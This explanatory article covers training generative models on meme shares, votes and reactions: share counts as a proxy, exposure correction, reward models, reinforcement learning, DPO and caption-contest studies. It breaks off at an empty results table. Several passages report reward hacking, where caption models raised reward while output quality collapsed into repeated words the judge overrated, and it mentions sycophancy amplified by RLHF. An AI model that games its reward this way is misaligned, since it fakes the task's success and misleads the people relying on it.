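# Using Meme Shares and User Reactions to Train Generative Models

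## How shares and reactions become training data

An internet meme is a joke, usually a captioned image or short video, that people copy, alter and share. A generative model is a computer program that learns from many examples to produce new text or images, which can include meme captions or whole memes. Developers usually then train the model further by rewarding the outputs that people prefer. Memes seem well suited to this second stage because people leave a record when they enjoy them, by sending them to friends, voting on them or tapping a laughing face. Training on this record means treating it as evidence of what people find funny and adjusting the model to produce more of it.

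A share is the act of passing content on to other people, publicly or in a private message. A reaction is any recorded response to content, including likes, laughs, votes, clicks, reuse and shares. Engagement is how much people interact with content or a product, measured by clicks, shares, replies, time spent or return visits. No published system appears to have trained a generative model directly on counts of meme shares, so most conclusions about shares must be drawn from systems trained on other reactions. *RLNVR* (2025) comes close, describing a method for training a model to write social media posts that normalises the engagement each post receives against a baseline and uses the result as a noisy reward.

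When someone forwards a meme about pointless meetings to a group chat of former colleagues, the platform logs the account, the item, the destination and the time. The sender may have found the meme funny, or found it flat but known that one friend in the chat would love it. They may have wanted to show that they still belong to the group, to mock whoever made the meme, or to find company in their outrage at it. The log entry is the same in each case, so a developer who wants a funnier model can't tell from it whether the sender laughed.

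### Why people pass things on

Liking does play a part in what people share. Sharma and Cosley (2014), in *Studying and Modeling the Connection between People's Preferences and Content Sharing*, recruited 87 pairs of Facebook friends, showed each pair the same list of films, and let the friends rate films and recommend them to each other. People gave the films they shared an average of 4.18 out of 5, compared with 3.70 for the films they did not share. When both friends had rated a shared film, senders gave it an average of 4.19 and recipients 3.88. A share is therefore better evidence of the sender's taste than of the recipient's, even when the sender picked the film for one particular friend.

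The same experiment revealed a problem with using share counts to measure quality. Among people who shared anything, some shared only one film and one person shared 17. When Sharma and Cosley tried to predict which films people would share, predictions based on a film's public rating and popularity were about as accurate as chance. Predictions based only on how often the sender shared things were correct 69% of the time. A share count therefore partly reflects whether prolific sharers happened to see the item. One participant also mentioned telling friends about films they hated, as a warning.

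Friends may privately send each other memes they don't like, whereas a "recommend" button for films invites people to pass on what they like. Song, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mess Up My Algorithm*, interviewed 21 young adults in Korea who regularly swap memes over Instagram direct messages. They describe these exchanges as phatic communication, talk that keeps up a relationship but conveys little information, like a remark about the weather. Some memes referred to an earlier conversation or teased the recipient in a way both friends enjoyed. Others bored or frightened recipients, and one interviewee described a friend who passed on unpleasant content so as not to be the only one feeling disgusted. Luo and Ng (2025), in *Exploring the Mediating Role of Online Social Capital*, call meme sharing a form of "social grooming", which fits these accounts well.

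Many of the interviewees believed that opening a friend's meme changed what Instagram recommended to them afterwards. Song and colleagues did not test that belief against the platform's behaviour. They propose that platforms give signals from private messages less weight by default, and raise the weight only when someone engages repeatedly with the same sender or the same type of content. A developer of a meme generator could apply the same rule, but the model would learn more slowly from people who do use private messages to trade their favourite jokes.

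The effect of group loyalty on sharing is clearest in research on news. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) showed 1,015 Americans 36 political headlines, half of them false. One randomly chosen group judged whether each headline was accurate, and the other said whether they would consider sharing it. The first group rated true headlines as accurate 55.9 percentage points more often than false ones, but the second group was only 5.9 points more likely to consider sharing true headlines than false ones. They were 19.3 points more likely to consider sharing headlines that suited their politics than headlines that didn't. Only 15.7% of Republicans in the first group rated a false headline about migrants arrested with suicide vests as accurate, but 51.1% of those in the second group would have considered sharing it.

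Pennycook and colleagues argue that people don't care more about their side than about the truth. In a second survey, people rated accuracy as more important to their sharing than whether the content was funny, surprising, interesting or politically agreeable. The researchers think social media draws attention away from accuracy and towards pleasing followers or signalling membership of a group. By having people judge each headline's accuracy just before deciding whether to share it, they estimated that 51.2% of the willingness to share false headlines came from inattention, 33.1% from confusion about what was true and 15.8% from a real preference for other things over accuracy. Rating the accuracy of one unrelated headline at the start of a session at least doubled the gap between people's willingness to share true and false news. If a prompt that small can change the data, shares are weak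 evidence of settled preferences, and a model trained on them may not learn what people want.

Outrage, a mixture of anger and disgust at a perceived moral wrong, also makes people share. In *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (2024), McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues found that the 730 participants in an experiment were more willing to share headlines that provoked outrage, and that this held equally for true and false headlines. In the researchers' Facebook data, links that drew more Anger reactions also collected more shares from people who had not opened them. Other emotional reactions showed a similar pattern, so the Facebook finding may apply to strong emotion in general. The Berkman Klein Center's notice of the study, published under the same title (2024), includes the researchers' warning that ranking algorithms may promote an article even when users meant their outrage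 as criticism of it. A training reward based on shares would likewise count critical shares in an article's favor.

Metzger, Flanagin and colleagues (2021) point out in *From Dark to Light* that people also spread things to ridicule or debunk them. Their coders read 6,809 replies to tweets containing misinformation and judged that 35.2% expressed disbelief, 18.8% expressed belief and the rest showed neither. When they ran an automated classifier on a much larger collection of comments from three platforms, it classified only 15% of comments on false claims as expressing disbelief. Both figures describe comments, so they are only indirect evidence about shares, but they show that some of the activity around a post comes from people who reject it.

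People use even political memes for different reasons. Zhang and Gearhart (2022), in *It's Obviously Funny to be a Meme*, surveyed 1,000 Facebook users in the United States. Those who often viewed and shared political memes without making any tended to use them for entertainment, while frequent sharing and creating was also associated with using memes to follow politics. None of these studies measures what proportion of meme shares come from amusement alone. It is probably higher than for news, since most memes are jokes. Still, a share count is a proxy, a quantity a developer measures in place of what they want.

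### From a log of reactions to a preference pair

Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user knowingly gives, such as a vote or a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is a judgement inferred from what the user does for another purpose, such as sharing a meme or reusing an image. People who vote in a caption contest answer roughly the question the developer cares about, which people who forward a meme were never asked. Developers still want implicit feedback because it is plentiful and they don't have to pay anyone to produce it.

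The usual route from such feedback to a trained model has five steps:

1. The developer logs reactions, along with what each person saw.
2. The developer corrects the counts for exposure, meaning how many people had the chance to react to each item.
3. The developer uses the corrected figures to form preference pairs. Each pair holds two outputs for the same prompt, with one marked as preferred.
4. The developer trains a reward model on the pairs. This is a separate model that gives any output a score predicting how much people would prefer it.
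5. The developer trains the generative model by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The model produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

The second step can reverse a ranking. Suppose meme A has 40 shares from 10,000 views and meme B has 30 shares from 2,000 views. A has more shares, but its share rate is 0.4% and B's is 1.5%, so B does almost four times as well per view. A gap this size is unlikely to be due to chance. Allowing for sampling error, A's underlying rate is about 0.3% to 0.5% and B's is about 1% to 2%.

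The rate still leaves out who saw each meme. Suppose both memes are about office life, and the platform showed B only to office workers while it showed A to all sorts of people. The totals for A could then break down like this:

| Meme and audience | Views | Shares | Share rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, office workers | 1,000 | 25 | 2.5% |
| A, everyone else | 9,000 | 15 | 0.17% |
| A, total | 10,000 | 40 | 0.4% |
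| B, office workers | 2,000 | 30 | 1.5% |

Among office workers, A is now ahead again. No one could have learned this from the two original rates alone. The most reliable fix is to show both memes to randomly chosen people from the same audience. When that is impossible, developers look for comparisons in which little else differs. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, used past advertisements in which the advertiser had changed only the wording, keeping the same image, title and targeting. Isajanyan, Shatveryan and colleagues (2024), in *Social Reward*, matched popular and unpopular images on prompt and exposure time.

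Silence is harder to correct for. The share rate counts 9,960 views of A and 1,970 views of B as if each viewer had rejected the meme. Some will have disliked it, but others laughed and kept scrolling, never took it in, or sent a screenshot through another app. Zhang and Gearhart cite the 90-9-1 rule, a rule of thumb that 90% of users in online communities only look, 9% contribute sometimes and 1% produce most of the content. If that is roughly right, most viewers would stay silent whatever they thought of the joke. Silence can also hide irritation. Of the 21 people Song and colleagues interviewed, 18 dealt with unwanted memes by scrolling past or by marking the occasional post "Not Interested", and blocking the friend who sent them seemed too drastic.

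Once the developer has settled on a comparison, each preference pair is one row of data containing the prompt, the two memes, and a label showing which meme won. Both memes should answer the same prompt, because otherwise the pair may only record that people prefer jokes about cats to jokes about tax. The row leaves out how far apart the two memes' rates were, although the developer has that information. Jiang and colleagues instead trained a reward model directly on each advertisement's click rate, and it was worse at ranking similar texts than a model trained on pairs. Ranking matters more than the exact rate for a caption writer, who is often choosing between two versions of nearly the same line.

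### The reward model

The standard way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It gives each output a reward, r, and turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here exp is the exponential function. If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, then exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 gives 0.73, so A has a 73% chance of being the preferred one. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, and adding ten to every reward would change nothing. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, treat the formula as one member of a wider family in which the chance of preference depends only on this difference. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and sycophancy is a model's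 tendency to agree with or praise users who need correcting.)

The share rates from the example fit into the same formula. If a viewer sees both memes and decides on each separately, with a 0.4% chance of sharing A and a 1.5% chance of sharing B, the viewer will usually share neither. When the viewer shares exactly one, it is B about 79% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.33 in B's favour.

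A reward model is usually a language model with its final layer replaced so that it outputs a single number instead of the next word. Training adjusts the model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices in the data. The model learns features that tend to go with winning, which lets it score memes that nobody has seen. Developers could not run reinforcement learning without this ability, because people won't vote on the hundreds of thousands of memes that a partly trained generator produces.

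But the reward model picks up whatever features predict the label. The formula gives each output one number, r, and doesn't record why people preferred it. If some people share memes out of amusement and others out of loyalty or anger, all of their shares raise r, and the model will learn to score a meme highly for being infuriating. A single scale also hides disagreement. When half the audience strongly prefers A and the other half strongly prefers B, the model gives A and B equal rewards, as it would if nobody had a preference.

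### Training against the reward

In the last step the developer adjusts the generative model to make this quantity as large as possible:

expected reward − (KL divergence) / η

Expected reward is the average score the reward model gives to the generative model's outputs. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the generative model has moved from where it started. For each output sampled from the trained model, one divides the trained model's probability of producing it by the starting model's probability, then takes the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over many outputs. It is zero if the two models behave identically and large when the trained model favours outputs the starting model would almost never have produced.

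The symbol η (eta) is the optimisation strength, which controls how far training can move the model from its starting behaviour to increase reward. A larger η allows more movement because it shrinks the penalty. Shapira and colleagues write β for η, but Jiang and colleagues multiply the penalty by their β, so a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting behaviour.

Developers include the penalty because a reward model is reliable only on material similar to its training data. Without the penalty, a model trained to maximise the score will eventually produce odd outputs that the reward model overrates. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The penalty does not prevent every problem, and Jiang and colleagues had to add a second one for length because their model's advertisements became too long.

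Shapira and colleagues base their analysis on an exact formula for the ideal solution. The trained model's probability of producing an output equals the starting model's probability multiplied by exp(η × r), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the starting model writes only two captions, with equal probability, and the first has a reward higher by 1. With η at 0.1, the trained model writes the first caption 52% of the time. With η at 1, it does so 73% of the time, which matches how often people prefer that caption. With η at 3, it does so 95% of the time, although people would still pick the other caption in 27% of comparisons. Strong optimisation therefore makes the model produce the output that a moderate majority prefers almost every time, even when the reward model has measured that preference perfectly.

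Training algorithms only approximate this solution. A common one is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the model can change in each update. One can also use the reward model without training the generator, by drawing N candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. Raising N has much the same effect as raising η.

### Learning without a reward model, or without pairs

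Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches a similar result without a separate reward model or trial and error. It rearranges the exact formula above to solve for the reward. If the trained model's probabilities are the starting probabilities multiplied by exp(η × r), then an output's reward equals the logarithm of the ratio of its trained probability to its starting probability, divided by η, plus a constant that is the same for every output to that prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula because only the difference between rewards matters. The developer can therefore train the generative model directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the preferred output relative to the other. Faulty pairs do as much damage as they do with a separate reward model.

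A thumbs-up is also difficult to use because it usually applies to a single output, with nothing to compare it to. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a label of good or bad for each output, and it makes good outputs more likely and bad ones less likely relative to the starting model. The other option is to train a reward model to predict the reaction.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, took this second option at Meta, using the heart that users can attach to a chatbot's reply. They call the heart an implicit signal, although users who add one know they are giving a judgement. They labelled replies with a heart 1 and all others 0, which treated the lack of a reaction as a negative one. Only about 0.1% of replies got a heart, so the researchers over-represented those replies to make up 10% of a training set of one million examples.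 The resulting reward model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, because people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has just turned down their request. Han and colleagues tried filtering such cases out of the data, saw little improvement, and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the problem.

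## Reader votes in the New Yorker caption contest

Every week *The New Yorker* publishes a cartoon without a caption and invites readers to write one. Other readers then rate the entries online. Unlike people who share memes, these voters directly rate how funny a joke is. They also judge thousands of jokes about the same picture, and the system records how many people rated each one. If crowd reactions can make a model funnier, training on these ratings should do so.

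Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) released eight years of these ratings in *Humor in AI* and trained models on them. The dataset contains over 250 million ratings of more than 2.2 million captions for 365 cartoons, and the study appears to be the largest test so far of crowd votes as data on humour.

### How the votes become preference pairs

A typical contest attracts about 6,000 captions. The magazine's staff first remove entries that are offensive or unfunny or that contain personal information. Readers then rate individual captions as "unfunny", "somewhat funny" or "funny", worth 1, 2 and 3 points, and each caption's average score determines its rank. The editors consult this ranking but choose the finalists themselves.

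The system does not show all captions equally often. It uses a bandit algorithm, a method named after slot machines that divides attention between options that have done well and options it knows little about. In the basic version, each caption has a priority:

average rating + √(2 ln(4N²) / N)

N is the number of ratings the caption has received so far, and ln is the natural logarithm. Readers see the caption with the highest priority next. The second term is an uncertainty bonus that shrinks as the caption receives more ratings. It is 0.49 after 85 ratings and 0.19 after 821, so a caption averaging 1.2 after 85 ratings has about the same priority as one averaging 1.5 after 821. In the contest, captions in the bottom half received around 85 ratings each, and the top 5% received an average of 821.

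A raw count of "funny" votes would mostly measure how often raters saw a caption, and the average rating corrects for this. Raters could also click a button to show that they disliked a caption.

Zhang and colleagues formed preference pairs from captions for the same cartoon, keeping a pair only if the gap between the average ratings was at least three times the combined statistical error. For example, if one caption has 800 ratings with a standard deviation of 0.7 and the other has 85 ratings with a standard deviation of 0.45, the gap must be at least about 0.16 points. This rule removes most pairs in which one caption scored higher by chance, but it keeps pairs in which readers as a whole only slightly preferred one caption. The researchers drew 1,000 pairs from each contest in the training set.

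### What training on the votes achieved in 2024

Zhang and colleagues mainly worked with Mistral 7B, a small language model that anyone can download, and gave it written descriptions of the cartoons. They tried four ways of using the ratings:

- Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate captions that readers had ranked in the top 1,000.
- RLHF trained a reward model on the preference pairs and then trained the caption writer against it with PPO.
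- DPO trained the caption writer directly on the pairs.
- Best-of-N left the writer unchanged, generated 50 captions and kept the ten that the reward model scored highest.

Each version wrote ten captions for each of 91 cartoons it had not seen in training. Models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family then judged these against ten captions by human contestants. In one test, the judge chose the funnier group. In the other, it picked the best caption from each group and chose between those two. The table shows how often Mistral's ten captions beat ten from the middle of the readers' ranking.

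| Method | Funnier group | Funnier best caption |
|---|---|---|
| No training on captions | 25.8% | 12.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.3% | 8.2% |
| RLHF | 24.7% | 13.2% |
| DPO | 31.3% | 30.2% |
| Best-of-N | 35.7% | 10.4% |

DPO more than doubled the win rate for the best caption, and with 91 cartoons a rise that large is unlikely to be due to luck. The smaller differences in the first column could be due to luck. Best-of-N improved the group as a whole but not its best caption, which suggests that the reward model could filter out bad captions but either couldn't identify an outstanding one or had none to choose from. Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse, probably because most captions in the top 1,000 aren't very funny.

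The RLHF run is a clear case of reward hacking. Before reinforcement learning, Mistral's captions beat the median group 17.0% of the time, with a simpler prompt than the one used for the untrained model in the table. After 10 training steps the figure was 24.7%, which was the best of the run and is the result shown in the table. After 50 steps it was 5.0%, even though the average reward had risen from 0.006 to 0.259. Zhang and colleagues suspect that PPO pushed the model towards captions unlike any the reward model had learned from. Jokes may be especially vulnerable to this because changing a word or two can ruin them. DPO may have done better because it learns only from captions that people wrote and rated.

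Larger commercial models did far better than Mistral without any training on the votes. The GPT-4 judge rated ten captions from Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus funnier than the ten top-ranked human captions 54.4% of the time. But six hired raters preferred Claude's captions only about 35% of the time, and a former cartoon editor of the magazine preferred them 1.6% of the time, finding the human captions more concise and better phrased. The win rates in the table also come from GPT-4 judges, so they may overstate Mistral's performance too. The comparison with top contestants dates from 2024, and AI companies have since replaced both Claude 3 Opus and the GPT-4 judge several times.

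### Better judges

A model that judged captions as readers do would be useful both for scoring experiments and as a reward in training. On the standard test, a judge sees one caption from a contest's top ten and one ranked between 1,000 and 1,009, and must say which ranked higher. GPT-4 models were right about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025, Findings of EMNLP) raised accuracy to 82.4%.

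Part of the problem was that GPT-4o had made mistakes in 23.5% of the written cartoon descriptions. Correcting them raised its accuracy as a judge from 70% to 73%. Adding explanations of each joke by o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, raised accuracy to 76%. With GPT-4o's own explanations instead, accuracy fell to 71%.

Zhou and colleagues then tried persona prompts, which instruct a model to answer as a particular kind of person. GPT-4o scored 73.5% without a persona and 76.5% as a female lawyer, the best of nine personas. That is only six more correct answers on a test of 200 pairs, and the best of nine attempts could easily gain that much by chance. Asking GPT-4o to judge as Bob Mankoff, the former cartoon editor who created the contest, made no difference.

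Training on readers' votes helped much more. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 cartoons to choose the caption that readers had ranked higher. It then scored 82.4% on 100 new cartoons, or 79.4% without the explanations. GPT-4o with the best persona, worked examples and explanations, but no fine-tuning, scored 67.3% on the same test. Five experts connected with the contest averaged 78% on a smaller set of pairs, and Mankoff did best with 85.3%. The fine-tuned model was about as good as an expert at predicting readers' votes. Its training pairs were a tiny fraction of the votes available, so the method may also work for anyone with a smaller audience than *The New Yorker*.

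### Why a good judge may not produce a good writer

The standard test is easier than a reward model's task. The contest's tenth-best and thousandth-best captions differ greatly in quality, whereas a generator's captions for the same cartoon tend to be similar in quality. When Zhou and colleagues compared captions ranked 30 to 39 with captions ranked 300 to 309, their model's accuracy fell to 63.2%, and Mankoff's to 68%.

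A judge can also choose only from the captions it is given. If a generator produces a first-rate caption once in 500 attempts, a batch of 50 will contain one less than 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning is meant to overcome this by making good captions more frequent, but it also makes reward hacking more likely. Zhou and colleagues propose using their model to select generated captions, but their experiments cover only ranking.

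In *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Lange (2026) first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on 69,581 captions from the top 10% of each training contest. Lange then trained the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several captions for a cartoon and learns from how each one's reward compares with the group's average. One reward came from a humour judge that Lange had trained on reader preferences. Another measured whether a caption was both surprising and relevant to the cartoon, following the theory that a joke sets up an incongruity and then resolves it.

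The judge picked the funnier of two captions 65% of the time on new cartoons. After fine-tuning, GRPO barely changed the judge's average score for the generator's captions under any mix of rewards. To check this with people, Lange asked 46 participants to rank three captions for each of 20 cartoons, giving 920 rankings. Participants ranked the human caption first 66.4% of the time, the fine-tuned model's caption 18.9% and the GRPO model's caption 14.7%. The two models were statistically tied in direct comparison.

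Lange then tested whether the training updates had been too small. Raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by a factor of 100 lifted the humour judge's average score from 0.846 to 1.093 but made the captions worthless. In the runs that collapsed, the model gave the same answer to all 44 validation cartoons, such as "sorry" or the word "myth" repeated, and the judge scored these above real captions. Adding gibberish to the judge's training data as examples of bad captions didn't fix the problem, and it reduced the judge's accuracy on human captions from 81% to 62%.

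The judge's mistakes on real captions help explain this. One cartoon shows hunters camped on a mammoth's back. Readers preferred the caption "Pachydermatologists", which makes sense only if one sees the hunters as skin parasites, but the judge scored "I prefer it to the spray" higher. It had also learned to mark down captions containing the @ sign, which usually came before the contestant's name. Deleting the sign and the text after it raised scores in 70.5% of cases. The judge had learned from the votes what popular captions tend to look like, but little about how the words relate to the picture.

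Lange's judge was much less accurate than Zhou and colleagues' model, so the thesis doesn't rule out that a stronger judge would work. But *HumorGen* (2026) also found no clear benefit from preference training when it compared versions of a seven-billion-parameter model on 50 headlines from a joke-writing competition. The versions trained by supervised fine-tuning and by DPO each won about 64% of their comparisons with other models, and the GRPO version won 58%. Another language model did the judging, so these results don't show whether people would find the preference-trained versions funnier. Some researchers have turned to teaching models how jokes work. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026) trains models on the reasoning steps that connect a caption to its cartoon. It also describes HOMER, a caption-writing system by Shang and colleagues that builds on a theory of verbal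 humour and beat ordinary prompting.

### Loss of variety

Language models tended to repeat jokes before anyone trained them on caption votes, and training on a reward can make the repetition worse. When Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for jokes in 2023, over 90% of the 1,008 it produced were repeats of the same 25.

Zhang and colleagues measured variety by scoring how much the ten captions in each group differed in meaning. Groups of human captions scored about 0.75, whether or not the captions were popular. Mistral scored 0.53 before training and 0.49 with best-of-N selection, so choosing by reward made the captions more alike. Training raised the score to 0.58 with supervised fine-tuning, 0.60 with RLHF and 0.71 with DPO. The researchers suggest that DPO did well because its training data contained many different winning captions for each cartoon, which kept the model from producing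 only one type of joke. A developer building pairs from meme shares could do the same by using many winners per prompt instead of only the most shared one.

The RLHF score should be read with some caution because the researchers stopped that run early, before the reward hacking became severe. Lange's experiments show that output can become repetitive as training continues. At a low learning rate, the model still gave each of the 44 validation cartoons its own caption, but the share of distinct words in its output fell from 0.17 to 0.11 during training. At higher rates, all 44 captions became identical.

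A model can also write varied captions for each cartoon but repeat the same jokes across cartoons. In a second experiment, Lange trained models to make news headlines funny by replacing a single word. The models learned from the training data that jokes about Donald Trump's hair do well, and every version replaced "attack" with "toupee" in a headline about German police preventing a terrorist attack. A score that compares captions for the same cartoon would not detect this kind of repetition, but a daily user of the generator would soon notice it.

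### Selecting jokes instead of training the writer

An alternative is to generate jokes with a strong general model and use the votes only to choose among them. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, did this in a competition where systems wrote jokes about a headline or containing given words, and people chose between pairs of jokes. Their system came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish.

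They had Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 brainstorm associations and turn them into 50 candidate jokes for each task. After removing near-duplicates and jokes that broke the rules, they ranked the rest with a preference model. A language model compared jokes on 17 features, such as whether they had a clear punchline or subverted expectations, and a simple statistical model was trained to weight those features to match human choices. Within each of three collections of human preferences, this method predicted the winner 64% to 83% of the time. The competition ranked whole systems, so it's unclear how much of the success came from the selection method and how much from using three strong models to write the jokes.

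*HumorSkills* (Kim and Chilton, 2026) reports one of the newest comparisons with human jokes, though it uses older models. Its system writes captions for Instagram images in the style of Generation Z, people born from the late 1990s to the early 2010s. The system uses GPT-4o for most steps but writes the captions with a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on 80 highly upvoted Instagram comments. It writes 30 captions, half of which link the image to a familiar social conflict such as a break-up, and a language model picks the best five.

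The 32 people who rated the captions from 1 to 5 gave the system's captions an average of 2.27. Ordinary GPT-4o captions scored 0.21 lower, and the most upvoted human comments scored 0.08 higher. The 0.08 difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053), so people may be slightly funnier, but the data make a gap of more than about 0.16 points unlikely. All three averages were well below 3, which meant "somewhat funny". Kim and Chilton didn't test the parts of the system separately, so the upvoted comments may have contributed a lot or very little.

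Lange's participants clearly preferred human captions, while Kim and Chilton's barely did. The two studies used different models, kinds of joke and audiences, and any of these differences could explain the gap. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026.

### Whose sense of humour the votes describe

Tikhonov and Ivanov also tested whether a model trained on one audience's preferences could predict another's. They used Reddit votes, judgements by hired raters, and 2,543 comparisons by visitors to their own site, Humor Arena. The table shows how often each model predicted the winner; random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

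| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on hired raters | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Hired raters | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The Reddit model was the most accurate on its own data and almost useless on the others. Reddit votes are the most like meme shares of the three sources, since people cast them while browsing and the totals depend on when and where a joke appeared. The model may have learned some of these effects of timing and placement along with Reddit's taste. The collections also contain different sorts of jokes, so both the jokes and the audience differ between columns. Still, the hired raters' preferences predicted Reddit's fairly well, which suggests that some qualities of a good joke appeal to most people.

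Even within one audience, the average rating may describe few people's reactions. The ten best captions in each *New Yorker* contest averaged only 1.82 points, less than "somewhat funny". At most 41% of voters could have rated a caption with that average "funny", and the other 59% would then have found it not funny at all. The same average could also mean that 82% found it "somewhat funny" and 18% not funny. A reward based on the average gives both captions the same score, though most people would share only a joke that delighted them.

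The average vote is also a poor guide to what one person will choose. When Zhang and colleagues showed hired raters a cartoon with one top-ten caption and one ranked around 1,000, the raters picked the top-ten caption only 61% of the time. The experts in Zhou and colleagues' study agreed with the readers' ranking much more often, so the average voter's taste is closer to a cartoon editor's than to that of a random member of the public. Some of the hired raters may have been careless, but others probably didn't share the magazine's taste.

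Lange's participants, most of them under 30, agreed strongly about some cartoons and hardly at all about others. Agreement ranged from almost 0 to above 0.6, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Lange traced one low score to a caption about a salt lake, which is funny only to people who know that drivers test rocket-powered cars on salt flats. Of 42 participants, 26 said that at least one cartoon had no funny caption, even though each set included a human caption from the readers' top 10%. One participant wanted more dry humour and another wanted less. To please both, a developer would need to record who cast each vote and train the model to use that information.

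## Training a meme generator on human rankings

Unlike caption contest entrants, who all write for the same cartoon, meme makers choose from thousands of templates. These are stock images that people caption repeatedly, and each has its own conventions. *From Perception to Punchline* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents a meme generator called HUMOR (Hierarchical Understanding and Meme Optimization) that accounts for this by comparing a caption only with others on the same template. It is one of the most direct attempts so far to train a meme generator on preferences, although the researchers constructed most of those preferences rather than collecting them from people.

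### How HUMOR writes a caption

Li and colleagues started with a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an Alibaba model that can read images, and 3,713 memes from the web, of which they kept 368 for testing. They erased the text from each meme and recorded where it had been. Other models then guessed what the maker had wanted to express, as tags for emotion, theme and keywords, and wrote out reasoning that led from the blank image to the original caption. HUMOR learned to produce such reasoning itself, in three steps:

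1. It works out the template's general meaning. In "Distracted Boyfriend", a man turns to look at a passing woman while his girlfriend glares at him. The template stands for dropping something old for something new, and each person has a fixed role.
2. It explores several situations that fit. The man could be a manager who is impressed by a new employee while a senior colleague looks on, or a customer tempted by a new product.
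3. It picks the situation that suits the user's request and writes text for each position in the image. For a request about technology and Apple fans, the man becomes "Apple fans", the passing woman "iPhone 11" and the girlfriend "iPhone 10".

The second step seems to matter. When the researchers trained the same model on a single line of reasoning per meme, raters gave its captions 1.87 out of 5 for humour, compared with 2.39 for the untrained model. Exploring makes HUMOR slower, because it writes two to three times as much text for each caption.

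### Why scores from different templates don't compare

Suppose a developer has two templates, a kitten and a spreadsheet, each with a plain caption and a clever one. Every meme reaches the same number of similar people, with these invented results:

| Template | Plain caption | Clever caption |
|---|---|---|
| Kitten | 3% share it | 4% share it |
| Spreadsheet | 0.5% share it | 2% share it |

The clever caption raises the share rate on both templates, and quadruples it on the spreadsheet. But if the developer pools all four memes, the kitten with the plain caption has a higher share rate than the spreadsheet with the clever one. A reward model trained on such pairs can predict many winners just by recognising kittens, which doesn't help a generator caption a spreadsheet.

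Training within templates avoids this problem, but scores from different templates have no common zero point, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. If the best kitten caption scores 12 and the best spreadsheet caption scores 3, the developer can't conclude that the kitten meme is funnier. Li and colleagues argue that people, too, judge humour more consistently within a template than across templates.

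During reinforcement learning, the generator writes several captions for one image, and the reward model estimates the probability that each caption would beat each of the others. Adding up a caption's probabilities gives its expected number of wins. Suppose three captions have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The first would beat the second 73% of the time and the third 88% of the time, so its expected number of wins is 0.73 + 0.88 = 1.61. The totals for the second and third captions are 1.00 and 0.39. HUMOR turns these totals into target probabilities, for instance 54%, 30% and 16%. Training moves the generator towards the targets, while a KL penalty keeps it close to its starting behaviour.

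Li and colleagues describe this as a form of GRPO, the method Lange used for cartoon captions. They also added two smaller rewards, one for formatting the answer correctly and one for the quality of the written reasoning, which another model scored.

### Where the preference labels came from

Most of the reward model's training pairs set a real meme against a version that the researchers had reason to think was worse. There were five kinds of opponent:

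- the same image with unrelated text
- the original text in the wrong positions
- a duller rewrite of the text
- the original text with one or two words changed to weaken the joke
- a caption from the researchers' own partly trained generator

Such pairs take little effort to make, and for the first four kinds, which meme should rank higher is rarely in doubt. However, they mostly train the model to tell an intact joke from a damaged one, while improving a generator requires judging which of two intact jokes is funnier. The fifth kind comes closer to that, but if the real meme is always ranked higher, the reward model may learn to recognise machine-written text and score it low even when it is funny.

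Li and colleagues used human rankings mainly to check their results. They recruited 100 annotators to rank 10 to 15 memes on each of five templates. Annotators saw three memes at a time and picked their most and least favorite, which puts all three in order. The researchers then used Kendall's tau to measure how well each reward model's ranking matched the human one. Tau is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

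Before training, a reward model built on Keye-VL-8B, a model from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, scored between 0.05 and 0.29. After training, it scored 0.77 or 0.78 on every template. A score of 0.78 means it puts 89% of pairs in the same order as people. This is good evidence that constructed pairs can teach a model something about human taste, although five templates is a small test. Li and colleagues also describe the human rankings as a benchmark for training, and if the reward model learned from any of them, its agreement with people is overstated.

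The same pairs worked much less well on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reached only 0.14 to 0.56. It tended to prefer captions that named something visible, such as "coffee" for a panda holding a cup. Keye-VL, like people, preferred captions that treated the panda as a tired office worker. Training on shares could produce the same difference between models, since the data can only bring out a sense of humour that the starting model can represent.

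### How much funnier the memes became

Thirty people rated memes from each system from 0 to 5.

| Generator | Humour | Relevance | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|
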